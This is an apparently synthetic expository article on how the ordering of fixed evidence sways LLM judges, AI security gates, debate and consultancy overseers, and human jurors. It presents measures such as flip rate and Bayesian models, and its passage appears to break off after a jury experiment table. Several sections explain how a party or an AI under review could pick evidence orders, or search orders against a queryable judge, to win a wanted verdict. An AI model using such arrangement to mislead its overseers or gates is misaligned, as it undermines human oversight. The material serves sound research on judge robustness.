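# How the arrangement of evidence steers the verdicts of AI judges and human overseers

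## What counts as arranging evidence, and how its effect is measured

The arrangement of evidence is the order, grouping, layout and narrative sequence in which a judge meets a fixed set of facts. Teachers of classical rhetoric treated it as a separate skill from finding arguments and wording them. Trial lawyers still practise it, and psychologists have tested whether it changes jurors' verdicts. It now also matters when large language models (LLMs) grade answers, approve or block the actions of other programs, or judge arguments between AI systems, because a person or program has to decide what the model reads first. A change in judgment caused by the sequence alone is an *order effect*. It is called *primacy* if what comes first gets extra weight and *recency* if what comes last does.

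In an invented dispute, Vera says a removal firm cracked her glass table, and the firm denies it. Three witnesses supply seven facts, which nobody contests.

| Story order (by time) | Witness order (by who gave the evidence) |
|---|---|
| Vera: the glass had no crack on Monday evening. | Vera: the glass had no crack on Monday evening. |
| Driver: two blankets covered the glass in the van at 9:00 on Tuesday. | Vera: the glass had a crack at 18:00 on Tuesday. |
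| Neighbour: a loud bang came from the van at 9:20 on Tuesday. | Vera: a glazier said on Wednesday that one sharp blow had caused the crack. |
| Driver: Vera signed for the table without complaint at 11:00 on Tuesday. | Neighbour: a loud bang came from the van at 9:20 on Tuesday. |
| Neighbour: two children climbed on the table at 16:00 on Tuesday. | Neighbour: two children climbed on the table at 16:00 on Tuesday. |
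| Vera: the glass had a crack at 18:00 on Tuesday. | Driver: two blankets covered the glass in the van at 9:00 on Tuesday. |
| Vera: a glazier said on Wednesday that one sharp blow had caused the crack. | Driver: Vera signed for the table without complaint at 11:00 on Tuesday. |

In story order, the children climb on the table just before the crack appears. In witness order, the glazier's sharp blow comes just before the bang in the van. A reader could easily lean towards the firm after reading the first column and towards Vera after reading the second. But both columns contain the same information, because every sentence gives its witness and its time, so a patient reader could reconstruct either column from the other. A judge should therefore decide both the same way, unless the judge knows who chose the order and infers something from that choice.

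### Selecting, rewording and arranging

The *organizer* is the person, program or procedure that decides the arrangement. Arranging keeps every sentence and changes only its position. An organizer can often also select or reword evidence, which changes the evidence the judge receives. For example, Vera's lawyer could drop the children from the list (selecting) or change "a loud bang" to "a crash of breaking glass" (rewording).

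Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, distinguish arranging evidence from changing it. They study gates, in which a language model reads an AI agent's proposed action, the policy, and the conversation, and answers allow, ask a human, or block. The person who submits the request may want it allowed, and in their threat model that person "reorders the evidence but does not add, remove, or reword any of it".

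American courts have separate rules for the order in which evidence is presented and for its selection. Rule 611(a) gives the trial court reasonable control over the order in which the parties present evidence, as Capra explained in *Possible Amendment to Rule 611(a)* (2021), a memorandum to the committee on evidence rules. Rule 106 covers selection. When one party introduces part of a document, the other may require the rest to be introduced at the same time if fairness calls for it, according to the text in Carolina Academic Press's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023).

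The line between arranging evidence and changing its content is sometimes unclear, especially where a sequence implies a cause. Lascarides (1992), in *Knowledge, causality, and temporal representation*, compares "John hit Max. Max turned round." with the same events told in reverse. Readers take the blow to have caused the turn in the first version, but to have followed it in the second. Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, point out that hearers infer these relations, which the sentences don't encode. They do so partly from what they know about the world, which is why "The glass broke. John dropped it." still reads as a drop and then a break. The inferred order can even be part of what a speaker asserts, since someone can deny that "Peter left and Mary got angry" and affirm the same two clauses in the opposite order without contradiction.

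The same problem arises if the times are removed from Vera's dispute. "Vera signed for the table. A loud bang came from the van" implies that the bang came after delivery, which is false. Reordering is therefore purely a change of arrangement only when the sentences state when things happened, or when the order of events doesn't affect the verdict.

Headings are easier to classify. A heading that gives the driver's name above the driver's facts repeats what the sentences already state. The heading "Damage in transit" above the same facts adds an eighth claim, the one in dispute. An experimenter who places a false note above the evidence has also added evidence, even if the note looks like formatting. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example with AI judges that could inspect a database themselves after an agent had moved its contents. Two judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived,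 but one of them had also read a false pre-screening note. That judge deferred to the note's supposed expert author and marked the run as a failure.

A summary selects, rewords and arranges evidence at the same time, so a verdict that changes with the summary is only weak evidence of the effect of arrangement. Rule 1006 in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* allows summaries of records too bulky to examine in court, and in its note the committee corrects courts that had held that such a summary is "not evidence". A chart used only to illustrate falls under a different rule. Committee minutes from the U.S. Courts show that the drafters distinguished these aids from material that a party offers to prove a fact.

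### Three kinds of judge, and who organizes for them

An *LLM judge* is a large language model asked to give a verdict, a score or a preference. Most often it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The gates that Bounite and Iklassov study are LLM judges that read a case file instead of two answers.

The other two judges come from *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed solution is to have a second strong system point out flaws in the first one's work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) examines what a safety argument built on that idea would have to assume.

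In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules of *debate*, in which the judge acts as a referee. Two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues support with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only make quick checks can directly verify answers to questions in the class NP. With optimal play in a debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. However, the proof assumes that the judge is a fixed algorithm, and Irving and colleagues treat whether debate works with human judges as an empirical question.

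*Consultancy* is the one-sided counterpart of debate. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge can question the expert before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for comparison with debate. With people as the experts, judges who had not read the story they were asked about chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers traced 52% of the errors in these consultancies to experts who obscured the relevant evidence.

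The effect depends a lot on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), consultancy left human accuracy roughly unchanged (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Debate had mixed results when language models judged. In one version of the experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance.

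The third judge is the *human overseer*, who may never see a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer, as in consultancy. Other overseers review research done by AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes in such work are disproportionately the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

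Who arranges the evidence depends on the setting. At a gate, the party that assembles the request also orders its evidence. In consultancy, and in any report that an agent writes on its own work, the AI under review decides what the judge sees first. When the record is too long to read, a separate program may summarize it for the overseer, which lets that program select the evidence as well as order it.

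Sometimes a fixed procedure arranges the evidence, and nobody chose that procedure with the verdict in mind. In the detective debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), each side opens with preselected facts in its favour, but the debate's structure determines who speaks first. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters select the quotations and write the arguments, but the judge's screen lists the quotations in the order they appear in the story.

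Bounite and Iklassov found an ordering effect in Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 attacks on AI agents. A random number that the Python programming language draws at start-up determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the list that an agent read. Sorting the list by name removes this randomness but puts the attacker's tool first, because the attacker tools' names all begin with a capital letter, the harmless tools' names do not, and computers sort capitals first. For one agent, the attack success rate was 18.8 percentage points higher with the sorted list than with the reverse-sorted list. The agent was picking tools rather than weighing evidence, but alphabetical order in a case file could bias a judge in the same way.

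### Flip rate, net position bias and repeat baseline

An experimenter has to submit the same case at least twice to test for an effect of arrangement. With LLM judges, this usually means showing answers A and B, then showing them again in reverse order. Suppose a judge decides ten such pairs as follows.

| Number of cases | Winner when A comes first | Winner when B comes first | What won both times |
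|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | answer A |
| 3 | B | B | answer B |
| 2 | A | B | whichever came first |
| 2 | B | A | whichever came second |

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the arrangement changes. Here it is four in ten. *Net position bias* is the average advantage of one position. The answer in first place won ten of the judge's 20 verdicts, so the net bias is zero.

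Suppose that in *f* of *N* cases the judge picks the first-placed option both times, and in *s* cases the second-placed option both times. The flip rate is (*f* + *s*)/*N* and the net position bias is (*f* − *s*)/*N*. The net bias is never larger than the flip rate and can be far smaller.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same idea to judges that grade their preference instead of just naming a winner. A verdict scores +2 if the answer in first place is much better, 0 for a tie and −2 if the answer in second place is much better. Half the difference between the scores from the two orders measures the preference for the answer, and half their sum measures the preference for first place. If an answer gets +2 in first place and a tie in second place, both preferences are one point. This assumes equal steps on the scale, which is doubtful near the ends.

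This kind of cancellation happens in real data. When Bounite and Iklassov changed only Python's random number, 7.0% of the verdicts on attacks against the model Gemma-3-27B changed, but the overall success rate stayed at 8.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant position effect on 24 of 29 questions when each was tested individually. Across all 29, it favoured the first answer on 17, which is not a significant overall preference.

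A net bias of zero is reassuring only if nobody picks the order. In the table, A wins three of the ten cases whatever the order, and four others flip with it. An organizer who knows how the judge reacts can therefore choose orders that give A as many as seven wins or as few as three.

A case file like Vera's has no first and second answer. The flip rate still applies, and the closest measure to net bias is the change in the share of verdicts that go to one side. But a flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of orders tested, because the more orders a tester tries, the more cases will flip at least once. Seven facts allow 5,040 orders. Bounite and Iklassov saw 1.5 to 2.3 times as many verdicts change across three to six random numbers as between two.

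A verdict can also change by chance, because language models often pick their words partly at random. The *repeat baseline* is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter submits the identical input again. If the judge in the table changes one verdict in ten on a plain repeat, only 30 of the 40 points exceed what repetition alone produces. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each of 972 original prompts twice to measure this baseline and report the "excess" over it. The excess can slightly understate the effect, since a chance change sometimes undoes a change that the altered prompt caused.

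The baseline depends heavily on how the model runs. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) removed the randomness from four small judges, and no verdict changed when they repeated 100 pairs. Identical runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash through a commercial service changed 13.8% of the outcomes on Agent Security Bench. Order can have an effect even when the excess over the baseline is zero. Bounite and Iklassov describe an attack that succeeds with probability 0.5 under one order and 0.6 under another. Two runs under different orders disagree half of the time, and so do two runs under the first order, so the difference shows only in the success frequencies over many runs.

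Other papers use different names for these quantities. Bounite and Iklassov call the flip rate "influence" and the repeat baseline the "floor". *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports position consistency, which for a pair of answers is one minus the flip rate. It also reports preference fairness, which corresponds roughly to net position bias on a scale from −1 to 1, and repetition stability, which is the share of repeated trials that give the most common verdict.

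None of these measures shows which verdict was right. If a judge finds for Vera in story order and for the firm in witness order, one verdict is wrong, but comparing them does not reveal which. At a gate with three possible answers, both could be wrong. Shaik and colleagues could measure accuracy because their pairs came with a reference answer. When a verdict flips, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. Their judges were right on 47–51% of the flipped pairs in the original order, and therefore on 49–53% in the other, which is about chance in both. On the pairs that did not flip, they were right 60–69% of the time, so 31–40% of the stable verdicts were wrong.

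## What a rational judge would do, and how people depart from it

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how a judge should revise a belief as evidence comes in. Under this rule, the order of the evidence cannot change the final belief, as long as the judge keeps all the evidence and correctly accounts for any overlap between items.

### Why the order drops out of Bayes' rule

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the claim that the removal firm cracked Vera's table, suppose the bang from the van has a ratio of 4, and Vera's signature without complaint has a ratio of 1/4. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*).

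final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Changing the order of the factors doesn't change their product. A judge who starts at even odds (a probability of 0.5) and hears about the bang first goes to 4 to 1 (0.8), then returns to even odds on hearing about the signature. If the judge hears about the signature first, the odds drop to 1 to 4 (0.2) and then return to even.

This simple product assumes that the items are independent once we fix whether the claim is true. If they aren't, the ratio for each item has to take account of the items before it. The order still drops out, because both routes lead to the joint probability of the same two items:

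P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₂ | H) × P(E₁ | E₂, H)

The same equation holds if the claim H is false, so the ratio between the two cases is also the same in either order.

Suppose a second neighbour reports the bang, but only because the first one told her about it. Each report alone has a ratio of 4. Together they still have a ratio of 4, because the second adds nothing once the judge has the first. A judge who treats them as independent wrongly gets 16, whichever report comes first. Order matters if the judge notices the copying only when the original report comes first, because the judge then ends at 4 to 1 in that order and at 16 to 1 in the other.

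The proof covers only the final belief, so an organizer can still influence a Bayesian who stops reading early. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) revealed the same data points in different orders to language models and to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that updates by Bayes' rule. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, though its uncertainty shrank sooner when the most informative points came first. The language models' final state could depend on the order.

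Many errors of judgment don't make the order of the evidence matter. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* uses a weighted version of Bayes' rule, with one weight on the belief so far and another on the new evidence. Someone who gives every new item too little weight, or too much, still reaches the same belief in every order. Biswas and colleagues found that 240 people updated their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy at roughly half the Bayesian rate, but such slow updating doesn't by itself make order matter.

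Underweighting the earlier belief makes the verdict depend on the order of the evidence, because each new item shrinks the effect of everything before it. Suppose a judge takes the square root of the current odds before multiplying by the next likelihood ratio. If the bang comes before the signature, the odds start at 1, rise to 4, and then fall to √4 × 1/4 = 1/2, a probability of 0.33. The reverse order gives 0.67, so the later item has more influence in both cases.

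If a judge's answers vary with the order of the evidence, they cannot all be close to the Bayesian answer. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) turn this into a lower bound on a model's average distance from the Bayesian prediction, which must be large if the model's probabilities differ a lot between orders that should not matter. Consistency across orders does not show that a judge is Bayesian, since a judge who ignores the evidence is also consistent. Chlon and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models, though sensitive to order, came within 0.04 bits of the Bayesian prediction on average in simple tasks of predicting the next symbol after 256 examples. A case file with a few conflicting items is a much harder test than these tasks.

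### When a chosen order is evidence

The proof treats the order as if it came from nowhere. If someone chose it, a Bayesian should include the choice as a further piece of evidence, with its own likelihood ratio:

P(this order | the evidence, claim true) / P(this order | the evidence, claim false)

If the organizer sorted the file alphabetically or shuffled it, the ratio is 1 and the judge can ignore the order. The ratio is also 1 if a lawyer always puts the client's best evidence last, whether or not the claim is true. A partisan motive therefore doesn't make the order informative to a judge who has all the evidence, unless the choice of order also depends on something relevant to the claim that the judge can't see.

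Suppose the firm's lawyer has watched footage from inside the van that neither side put in evidence. A lawyer who saw the glass break would put the evidence of the bang in the middle of the file 60% of the time, and one who saw it survive would do so 30% of the time. Finding the bang in the middle then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a judge's probability that the glass broke from 0.5 to 0.67. This order effect is rational, but it requires the judge to know how such lawyers behave, and a judge who guesses wrong will add an error while trying to correct for bias.

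A judge can learn more from the order of evidence while some of it is still to come. If the judge expects a party to lead with its strongest point and it leads with a weak one, the judge can reasonably infer that the party has nothing better. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game in which two contestants could see five sticks that were hidden from the judge. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other if the judge decided they averaged less. Each contestant could show the judge one stick.

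Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these people saw a stick that only just supported the contestant's side, their belief in that side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the weak evidence backfired. Among the other 238, the average was 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they paid attention.

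The contestants in this game were also selecting evidence, since four of the five sticks stayed hidden. A judge who later saw all five could calculate the average and would no longer need the inference from the first stick.

In other cases the order carries meaning. Chlon and colleagues distinguish these cases, such as a task in which the first example is the relevant one, from cases where the order is arbitrary. Averaging a model's answers over many orders makes sense only when the order is arbitrary.

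### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from Bayes' rule here is the *belief-adjustment model*, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992). A person holds a current belief and adjusts it for each new item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (sₖ − R)

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sₖ is the strength of that item. R is the reference point against which the person compares the item, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people evaluate whether a claim is true, strength runs from −1 to +1 and R is zero, so any supporting item raises the belief. (When they estimate a quantity, such as how likeable someone is, R is the current belief and the process works like a moving average.)

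The order effect comes from the weight. In the simplest case, the weight equals how far the belief can still move in the item's direction, which is 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for a supporting item and Sₖ₋₁ for an opposing one. The full model multiplies this by the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the result as a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more an opposing item lowers the belief and the less a supporting one raises it.

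With one item of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6, the model and Bayes' rule give these beliefs:

| Judge | Order | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment | +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Belief adjustment | −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Bayes' rule | ratio 4, then 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule | ratio 1/4, then 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

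In the first row, the supporting item closes 60% of the distance from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.8. The opposing item then removes 60% of 0.8, leaving 0.32. Both judges make the same first update but differ on the second. Going from 0.8 to 0.32 would take a likelihood ratio of 1/8.5, so the opposing item counts for about twice as much as it would have starting from 0.5.

If the supporting item has strength *p* and the opposing item has strength −*n*, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by *p* × *n*, whatever the starting belief. In the table this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An organizer can therefore shift the final belief more when the conflicting evidence is strong than when it is weak.

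The effect disappears if every item points the same way, because each supporting item of strength *p* multiplies the remaining doubt by 1 − *p*, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who update their view of a company's accounts as they work through the evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments testing the model, in which conflicting evidence produced recency, and more of it when the items were further apart in strength, as the formula implies. The recency persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

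All of this applies to *step-by-step* judgment, in which people revise their belief after each item. In *end-of-sequence* judgment, they hear everything first, combine it into one overall strength and adjust their belief once. If the two items in the table get equal weight, they cancel and the belief stays at 0.5. If the earlier item gets two-thirds of the weight, the combined strength is +0.2 or −0.2, so the belief ends at 0.6 or 0.4, on the side of the earlier item.

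Hogarth and Einhorn predicted this kind of primacy when people make a single judgment after a short series of simple items. They expected recency when people judge the same series step by step. Complex items should also produce recency, even with a single judgment at the end, because people can't keep all the items in mind and instead update their view as they go. Long series push judgments towards primacy because later items have less and less effect. The model could therefore reconcile experiments that found opposite effects, a conflict that *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* also describes. But the model is so flexible that almost any result could fit it unless the experimenter classifies the items and the way people process them in advance.

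### How well the model describes people

*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes a cleaner test with playing cards. A computer picked one of two decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants saw four cards drawn at random from the chosen deck and, after each card, stated their belief about which deck it was. Earlier cards stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect. Each person saw several sequences with the same cards in different orders.

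In the version where 60% of each deck's cards were its main colour, two blue cards and one orange give the blue deck a probability of 0.6, whatever their order. People's average answer was close, at 0.58, but their answers were about 9 percentage points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier. Whether it came first or second changed their answers by only 0.2 points.

The belief-adjustment model correctly predicts the direction of the order effect but not its pattern. If each card has a strength of 0.2, so that one blue card moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.6, the model gives a final belief of 0.616 with the orange card first, 0.584 with it second and 0.544 with it last. The model predicts a steady decline, but most of the observed effect came from ending on a conflicting card. One more blue card brought the answers back into line.

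Most of Sarnoff's participants showed almost no order effect, so the average mainly reflects the quarter to a third who were sensitive to order. For them, a conflicting card at the end lowered the belief by 25 to 57 points, often so far that they favoured the wrong deck.

Sarnoff tested another assumption that the model shares with Bayes' rule, that people need only their current belief, not the earlier evidence, to update on something new. After the card sequences, participants received starting probabilities matching the beliefs they had reached earlier, then updated on a single card. If the assumption held, they would reach the same belief in both tasks. In sequences that ended on a card agreeing with the majority, the belief after the fourth card was 6.9 points higher than in the single-card task. With more informative cards, the gap was 13.6 points. Sarnoff attributes the gap to people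 looking at the whole collection of cards, which a model with one running number can't represent.

Language models can show the opposite bias. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler, and found that it moved the stated beliefs of four models further when it came first. The effect was largest in a classifier that gives a probability without writing any text. Hogarth and Einhorn would expect primacy from a person who reads a long series and answers once, but this resemblance is not evidence that the cause is the same.

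### Why a chosen order can do more than an average one

Most experiments compare orders that the researcher fixed in advance or drew at random. An organizer with a stake in the verdict would look for the best one. Take two supporting items of strength +0.6 and two opposing items of strength −0.6, and apply the step-by-step model to all six possible sequences, starting at 0.5:

| Sequence | Final belief |
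|---|---|
| + + − − | 0.15 |
| + − + − | 0.29 |
| − + + − | 0.35 |
| + − − + | 0.65 |
| − + − + | 0.71 |
| − − + + | 0.85 |

The six beliefs average exactly 0.5, the Bayesian answer, so the effects cancel on average, as they can in net position bias. An organizer could still choose an arrangement that produces a belief as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.85.

An organizer who can test orders on a copy of the judge can search for a favorable one without knowing how the judge thinks. Suppose a random order produces the wanted verdict one time in five. The chance that five independent orders all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one succeeds about 67% of the time. With ten orders the figure is 89%. The flip rate, the chance that two random orders give different verdicts, would be only 32% (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so it is a poor guide to how often such a search succeeds. The search is easy to run against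 an LLM judge that the organizer can query freely. A human judge can't read the same file for the first time twice, so the organizer would need to test orders on stand-ins who react in a similar way.

The 67% figure holds only if each order has the same one-in-five chance in every case. A judge could also average one in five by giving the wanted verdict in every order for a fifth of the cases and in no order for the rest. Trying more orders would then not raise the success rate above 20%. If half of the cases have a 40% chance per order and the other half have none, five tries succeed in 46% of cases overall. To estimate what an organizer could achieve, a tester therefore has to try many orders of each case and report how the results vary between cases.

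Differences between judges also matter. Sarnoff's effect averages only 9 or 10 points, but an organizer who could identify the susceptible minority could change many of their verdicts by choosing which card comes last.

### Persuasion when the facts are fixed

Economists have mostly studied persuasion as a choice of which facts to disclose. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) instead holds the facts fixed and lets the persuader offer an interpretation of them. In its example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

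If one success rate governs all five startups, the investor should give the sixth a 57% chance of success. The persuader proposes that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count, which raises the prediction to 80%. The persuader's account also fits the record better, giving the observed sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the single-rate account. But the single-rate account is the true one in this example, so an investor who picks whichever account fits best will choose the false one.

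Persuaders face a trade-off, because an account that fits the facts closely makes them unsurprising and so gives the listener little reason to change their mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam argue that competition between persuaders therefore tends to neutralize the evidence. Each side offers an account that fits more closely, and listeners' beliefs end up near where they started. A persuader does better with private messages tailored to each listener than with one public message.

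The theory assumes a fairly naive listener, who judges accounts only by fit, never invents one, and makes no allowance for the persuader having seen the facts before choosing an account. The last assumption matters a lot in the startup example. The persuader could have placed the change at any of four points, and chose the one with the best fit. If the investor averages over all four, the story of a change fits 2.3 times as well as a constant rate, not five times. An investor who had given such a change a one-in-ten chance beforehand would then put the probability of success at about 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold qualitatively when listeners are more sceptical or average over accounts.

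Stating an interpretation adds a claim, so this theory is about something close to arrangement, not arrangement itself. But grouping the last three startups together could suggest the same interpretation without stating it. In psychologists' story model, jurors similarly look for the account that best covers the evidence. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to a persuader who supplies interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. That is closer to the position of someone who designs a report template before any evidence exists.

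Glazer and Rubinstein study a different kind of judge, one who follows the best possible rule but has little time. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, five independent facts each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all the facts and neither can lie, but the listener can hear only two facts in total. There are 32 possible combinations. If one debater presents both facts, the best rule still gives the wrong verdict in four of them. If both debaters present a fact simultaneously, the expected number of errors is five. If they speak in turn, it is three, using this rule:

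| First debater opens with | Replies that win for the second debater | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 | fact 3, 4 or 5 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or 5 | fact 1 or 4 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 | fact 1, 2 or 5 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or 5 | fact 1 or 3 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or 4 | fact 2 or 3 |

Suppose fact 1 favours Ann and fact 3 favours Ben. Under the best available rule, the listener decides for Ann if she opens with fact 1 and Ben answers with fact 3, but for Ben if he opens with fact 3 and Ann answers with fact 1. The same two facts lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the order in which the listener hears them.

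A reply also reveals what the speaker could not say. When Ben answers fact 1 with fact 3, he in effect admits that fact 2 favours Ann. Four combinations remain possible, and Ann has the majority in three of them. So the listener has good reason to follow the rule even after hearing both sides.

People seem to draw inferences of this kind. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, students imagined a friend praising the musician on the far left of a band. About 66% thought criticizing the adjacent musician was more persuasive than criticizing the one fourth from the left. In the earlier experiments, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer a report about Tuesday's television with one about Wednesday's rather than Thursday's, although either reply was equally good evidence.

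The best rule is hard to describe in ordinary language, and a listener without it does worse. In a more natural version, each debater goes down the list and names the first fact in their favour, and the listener draws conclusions from the facts they skip. The listener then makes seven errors instead of three. The benefit of any such rule also depends on the limit of two facts. If one debater could show three, the listener could ask for three supporting facts and never make a mistake.

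## Experiments with jurors

The belief-adjustment model, which gives each item of evidence a strength and combines the strengths into one running belief, doesn't fit the evidence at a criminal trial very well. Witnesses describe parts of the same events out of sequence and with gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors cope with this by working out a story of what happened, then choosing a verdict to fit it. In their experiment testing this *story model*, the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%, depending on the order of the same evidence. Other psychologists have reached conflicting answers on whether the side that jurors hear first or last has the advantage.

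### The story model

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) divide a juror's decision into three stages. The juror builds a causal explanation of the evidence, learns the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions, and looks for the verdict that best matches the explanation. Once jurors have built the explanation, they work from it rather than from the original evidence.

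The explanation is usually a story in which something happens, a person forms a goal and acts on it, and the act has consequences. Jurors take some of these events from the testimony and infer others, especially motives, from what they know about similar situations. A verdict is more abstract, a list of conditions about who did the act, in what state of mind and in what circumstances. A juror considering self-defence might have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" in the story is close enough to "unable to escape" in the instructions. If the story doesn't meet a required condition beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should find the defendant not guilty.

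Jurors can often build more than one story from the same evidence. Which one they accept, and how confident they are in it, depends on its coverage, coherence and uniqueness, according to Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*. Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. Applied to Vera's cracked table, the terms work like this:

| Quality | Meaning | In Vera's dispute |
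|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence the story accounts for | "The glass cracked in the van" explains the bang, but not why Vera signed without complaint. |
| Consistency | No contradictions within the story or with evidence the juror believes | "The children cracked it on Monday" contradicts the neighbour, who saw them on the table on Tuesday. |
| Plausibility | Agreement with what the juror knows about how things usually happen | Children who climb on a glass table could well crack it. |
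| Completeness | Presence of all the parts that a story should have, including causes and motives | No witness knows what made the bang. |
| Uniqueness | Absence of a rival story that is also coherent | The van and the children both make a coherent story, so the juror should be unsure. |

The order of the evidence matters in the model, even though none of these qualities depends on it, because a juror has to find a story before assessing it, and some arrangements make a particular story easier to find. When the evidence follows the sequence of events, causes and effects often appear together. When it is grouped by witness, the juror has to piece them together from several testimonies and may miss a link.

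### From interviews to an experiment

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986), people from jury pools watched a film of a murder trial, decided on a verdict individually and explained their reasoning in extensive interviews. They had organized the evidence into stories, and people who reached different verdicts tended to have different stories. Their understanding of the legal categories and the standard of proof was not linked to their verdicts in this way. These jurors seem to have disagreed much more about what had happened than about what the law required.

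Interviews can't show that the stories caused the verdicts. Questions about a juror's reasoning may prompt a story that wasn't there before, and a juror can pick a verdict first and justify it afterwards. A memory experiment avoided the first problem. As the blog OnFiction recounts, participants read 119 statements from the trial of a man named Johnson, who had killed a man named Caldwell. They gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story, and also falsely remembered more statements that fitted it but had never appeared in the evidence. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. Participants had apparently built a story without being asked for one, though perhaps only to justify their verdict.

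To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made each side's story easier or harder to build. They had 130 college students listen to a tape of 100 sentences summarizing the evidence in the Johnson trial, 50 for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. A judge's instructions then asked for a verdict of murder or not guilty. Each side's sentences came either in story order or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. Later authors usually cite this experiment from its 1988 journal publication. The 1987 paper gives these percentages of guilty verdicts:

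| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

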